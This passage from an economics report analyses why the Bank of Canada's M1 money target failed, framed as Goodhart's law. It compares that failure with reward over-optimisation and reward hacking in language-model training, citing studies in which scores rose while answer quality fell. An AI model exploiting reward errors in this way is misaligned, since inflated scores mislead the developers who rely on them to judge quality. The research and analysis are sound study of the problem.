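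That would fit Goodhart's law, but it would also fit a selection effect. Suppose a central bank compares five aggregates that are equally reliable in the long run. It will choose the one with the best record so far, which is partly due to luck. Afterwards that aggregate's luck will be no better than average, so it will perform like the other four. It will then have deteriorated the most, even though the bank's choice had no effect on it. This is likely in the situation Goodhart described, where each country picked the aggregate that had looked most stable until then.

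The broad aggregates, the alternatives to M1, also became hard to interpret, for reasons unrelated to M1 targeting and without being targeted themselves. They counted the savings accounts that much of the money leaving M1 moved into, so those shifts should have distorted them less. But the Bank of Canada reported that a housing boom and a wave of corporate takeovers had inflated their growth in 1980 and 1981, because banks financed so much of this activity.

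### Who left whom

The economist Thomas Courchene supported monetary gradualism and thought the restraint that began in 1975 was justified. But he argued in *Recent Canadian Monetary Policy* (1982) that the Bank itself "jettisoned monetary gradualism" in 1981 to pursue an exchange-rate goal. If so, Bouey had the order of events at least partly wrong, since the Bank was leaving M1 for reasons of its own. Laidler similarly writes that the Bank had begun to abandon money targeting in practice well before 1982. In 1981 it defended the exchange rate and let M1 shrink, while its M1 target was still formally in force.

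The Bank maintained that its aim was still lower inflation, which was also why it watched the exchange rate. In its report for 1982, it said that losing the target had changed how it described its policy but "not the policy itself". It also rejected the charge that it had protected the exchange rate too much, pointing out how far the Canadian dollar had fallen over the previous half-dozen years.

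This answers a different charge from Courchene's, because the Bank could keep the same final goal and still give up gradualism as the way of reaching it. In its own report, the Bank describes the pressure on inflation as "rather mild" in the later 1970s and "very strong" in the 1980s, and attributes much of the difference to the United States. Such a change hardly fits a policy of small, steady steps. In June 1982, with the currency at a record low of 76.8 US cents, the Bank let short-term rates rise by nearly 2 percentage points to prevent a speculative run, although the economy was in a deep recession.

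Courchene's view of gradualism is therefore well supported. It is harder to say whether M1 became unreliable before the Bank stopped using it as a guide. M1 had begun to drift from its old relationship in 1976, and the Bank's statements imply that it stopped using M1 as a guide in 1981, the year Courchene says it changed course. By then, the exchange-rate problem and the growing unreliability of M1 had each given the Bank a reason to look elsewhere. Once the Bank had stopped steering by M1, its target could no longer add to the pressure on the relationship, except through delayed effects of earlier restraint, yet money kept moving out of M1 through 1982.

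## What the case shows about proxy failure

The Canadian case is an awkward model for other fields because money kept leaving M1 after the Bank had stopped using it to guide policy. People in those fields mostly cite Goodhart's law to explain what happens when someone optimizes too hard for a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the goal. The comparison is still useful because M1 failed as a guide in two different ways, first because it was sensitive to interest rates and then because the demand for money shifted.

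### The general pattern

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2024), John, Caldwell and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any case in which a proxy diverges from its goal, even partly. In their scheme, a regulator pursues a goal by using a proxy to reward or select agents. In Hanoi in 1902, for example, French colonial officials who wanted fewer rats paid residents for each rat tail, and some residents began to breed rats.

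In Canada, the Bank was the regulator, low inflation was the goal and M1 was the proxy. The agents were depositors and the chartered banks, whose choices about accounts linked M1 to spending. Residents of Hanoi were paid for delivering rat tails, but nobody in Canada was rewarded for raising or lowering M1. People responded instead to the Bank's changes in interest rates.

John and colleagues list monetary policy as an example, with traders and banks as the agents. They argue that proxy failure can occur without anyone intentionally gaming the proxy, which fits Canadian depositors well. But their central claim is that rewarding or selecting on a proxy creates pressure that pushes it away from the goal. For M1, that pressure existed only to the extent that the target raised interest rates.

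Writers outside monetary policy have borrowed the general story of failed money targets more often than Bouey's remark. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* that he never expected people to use the law seriously, let alone across the social sciences. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) extends the law to financial regulation. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces it to monetary measures that broke down once central banks targeted them, and argues that the risk is greater in deep learning, where the measure is the target by definition. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to AI benchmarks, whose scores become less informative when developers train on the test questions or report results selectively.

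A search found nobody who applies Bouey's remark to AI, so the comparison with AI training below is this report's own analysis of the Canadian facts.

### Four types of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing a high value of the proxy also means choosing a lucky error. If the goal and the error vary equally, something that is 10 points above average on the proxy is, on average, only 5 points above average on the goal.
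- Extremal: pushing the proxy to unusual values leads into conditions where the old relationship doesn't hold. It may have been only a rough approximation, or a different process may take over.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes in a way that changes how the proxy and the goal are connected. In the simplest case, it changes the proxy and leaves the goal alone, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything.
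- Adversarial: other people, who have different goals from the regulator, cause the break.

They acknowledge that these categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed, so a poor fit with a monetary case is no great surprise.

The interest-sensitivity problem looks like a causal failure. Higher interest rates lowered M1 directly, before spending had changed much, so the Bank was moving the proxy in a way that largely bypassed inflation. Its position wasn't quite the same as the teacher's, since higher rates did eventually slow spending too. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal failure can occur even when the regulator understands the system perfectly. Even if the Bank had known exactly how M1 responded to interest rates, a small rate rise would still have been enough to hit its M1 target.

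No statistical relationship collapsed in this case. M1 could have kept responding to spending and interest rates exactly as before, and the target would still have called for too little tightening. This isn't a Goodhart effect under the strict definition in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which requires a collapse.

The shift in money demand is closest to the extremal type, in the version where a different process takes over, but the fit is imperfect. Daily-interest accounts and cash management changed how much M1 people needed for a given amount of spending. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the relationship changes because the regulator's pressure pushes the proxy past some threshold. M1 didn't pass a threshold. The interest rates of 1981 were extreme, but the M1 target was not the main reason for them. It is more accurate to say that conditions changed, partly because of the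 target and largely for other reasons. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift. *Why machines will still not rule the world* makes the related point that one can't tell from a good score on a fixed test how a model will perform once the distribution has shifted.

The shift was also adversarial under the paper's general definition, because depositors had different goals from the Bank and their actions broke the relationship. The paper's specific adversarial cases also require that the agents act on their knowledge of the regulator's proxy, or that the regulator give them an incentive tied to it. Depositors wanted interest, and banks had a reason to avoid the reserve requirement on demand deposits, but neither is the same as wanting to defeat the M1 target.

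Regressional error, which is present with any imperfect proxy, can't explain much here, because the shift of the early 1980s was many times larger than the typical error in Robert F. Lucas's pre-1976 equation.

### Comparison with learned rewards in AI

Developers of language models often can't write down a formula for a good answer. Instead, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model scores answers, and the developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Suppose the reward model scores long answers slightly too high. Some answers will score well because they are good and others because they are long, and training reinforces both. Once the easy improvements in quality have run out, more of the remaining gains in score come from length. The score keeps rising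 while quality levels off and may then fall. This is called over-optimisation, and training finds the reward model's errors just by searching for high scores.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, measured this in models trained on medical and science questions. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2023 for reward models trained on preferences, but here the reward came from a language model, the training judge, that graded each answer against a checklist. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge both graded answers to a separate set of questions. In the main medical run, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

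The stronger judge is also a language model and makes mistakes. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises, but a bias that changed as the answers changed might. So the researchers also looked at the answers, which had become more like templates.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. Such a reward still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. M1's omission of chequable savings accounts was similarly harmless for a growth target as long as their share stayed steady.

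How hard developers can safely push on a reward model depends on the evidence behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution:

average gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{D, log(1 + 2pN)})

Here σ is the spread in true quality, D measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, N is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. N comparisons cover at most 2N answers, of which about 2pN are relevant, and the comparisons can't help in choosing among answers they don't cover. The expected quality of the best of n answers grows only with the square root of log n, so if 2pN rises from a thousand to a million, the data limit rises by only about 41 per cent. Once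 D exceeds the logarithmic term, further training can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

The Bank also relied on a relationship estimated from limited data, about 80 quarters in Robert F. Lucas's equation. But more data from before 1976 would not have solved its problem, because it could not have shown how quickly Canadians would take up accounts that didn't exist yet.

The analogy with AI training holds best for the interest-sensitivity problem, where the Bank's own actions could bring M1 growth to its target without doing much to reduce inflation. An outside observer in 1981 could also have mistaken low M1 growth for success against inflation, much as one can mistake a rising reward for better answers.

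The comparison doesn't fit the shift in money demand. A training process tries huge numbers of answers and keeps whatever scores well, whereas the Bank wasn't searching for ways to make M1 look good and wanted it within a range rather than as low as possible. The two cases also differ in what happens when the pressure stops. If the developers in the medical experiment had stopped at step 240, they would have kept the better model, but the relationship kept deteriorating after the Bank eased its pressure on M1.

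People's reactions do matter in some uses of machine learning, such as credit scoring. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Hennessy and Charles Goodhart, after whom the law is named, model a statistician who builds a prediction formula from unmanipulated past data and then publishes it. Future applicants can change their own figures at a cost. If the formula gives β points for each unit of some figure, and changing the figure by *a* units costs c*a*²/2, an applicant does best with *a* = β/c, which raises the score by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, each applicant adds half a unit and gains 1 point at a cost of 0.5.

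The statistician can correct for this by subtracting 1 point from everyone. Applicants still have to manipulate their figures, because anyone who didn't would now score too low, so they all spend effort and gain nothing. If the effort required depends on the percentage change in the figure instead, the statistician has to reduce β.

This correction works only if the statistician knows how much money or effort manipulation takes. The Bank had no comparable knowledge about the new accounts. Canadian depositors also weren't trying to influence anyone's forecast, so the credit applicants are more like the people of Hanoi than like the depositors.

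### Remedies

The least drastic remedy is to check the proxy against other evidence. In the medical experiment, the stronger judge showed when to distrust the training score, but it cost about 20 times as much, so the researchers could use it only occasionally. The Bank also had better evidence, but it arrived late. After 1982 the aggregates were too unreliable to guide policy, but the Bank still used them to check its forecasts. According to Freedman, if money was growing quickly while the staff projected low inflation, they looked for a financial innovation that could explain the growth. If they found none, they reconsidered the projection.

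Re-estimating the proxy helps if the new data arrive in time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round. Developers can pause training while they collect the feedback, but the Bank had to keep setting interest rates while the shift was under way.

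Widening the proxy has had mixed results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. Yang and colleagues tried a related method, ignoring a random part of the checklist at each training step so that no single shortcut worked every time. Leaving out about half of the criteria reduced the largest model's decline on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4, so most of the decline remained. Combining proxies works best when their errors differ and partly cancel, but M1A, the Bank's wider aggregate, only replaced one error with another.

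Dropping the proxy left the Bank without an explicit target for about eight years. Inflation still stayed between 3 and 5 per cent for most of the 1980s, as Thiessen recounts, but the Bank had trouble explaining its decisions, and the public had no obvious basis for judging them. For a time, the Bank used total spending in dollars to guide its internal forecasts, but it decided against making this a public target, partly because people might have seen that as too intrusive.

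In February 1991, the Bank and the government announced targets for inflation itself of 3 per cent by the end of 1992 and 2 per cent by the end of 1995, with a range of 1 point on either side. Thiessen doubts that this would have happened so early without a new goods and services tax, since the government wanted to stop the tax's one-time effect on prices from feeding into wages. Core inflation, which excludes food, energy and changes in indirect taxes, then stayed within the range for most of the decade. The targets probably deserve some credit, though Freedman notes that the United States and Germany also kept inflation low without them.

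Central banks still needed a proxy when they targeted inflation directly. Monetary policy works with a lag, so a central bank that waits for current inflation to leave the target range will act too late. It has to set rates according to where it expects inflation to be in one or two years. In Freedman's account, the inflation forecast effectively became the new intermediate target. Academics had earlier been unenthusiastic about inflation targets, largely because they assumed that central banks would respond to current inflation.

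The forecast is still a better proxy than M1. The staff can take account of the exchange rate, the aggregates and anything else that seems relevant, and they can change how they produce the forecast without changing the public target. The forecast depends on relationships estimated from past data, so the Lucas critique applies to it too. But after a year or two, actual inflation shows whether the forecast was right.

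The nearest equivalent in AI is training on tasks with checkable answers, where the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. Yang and colleagues note that this works well where a ground truth exists. Open-ended medical advice has no ground truth that is easy to check against during training, so they used a checklist and a judge.
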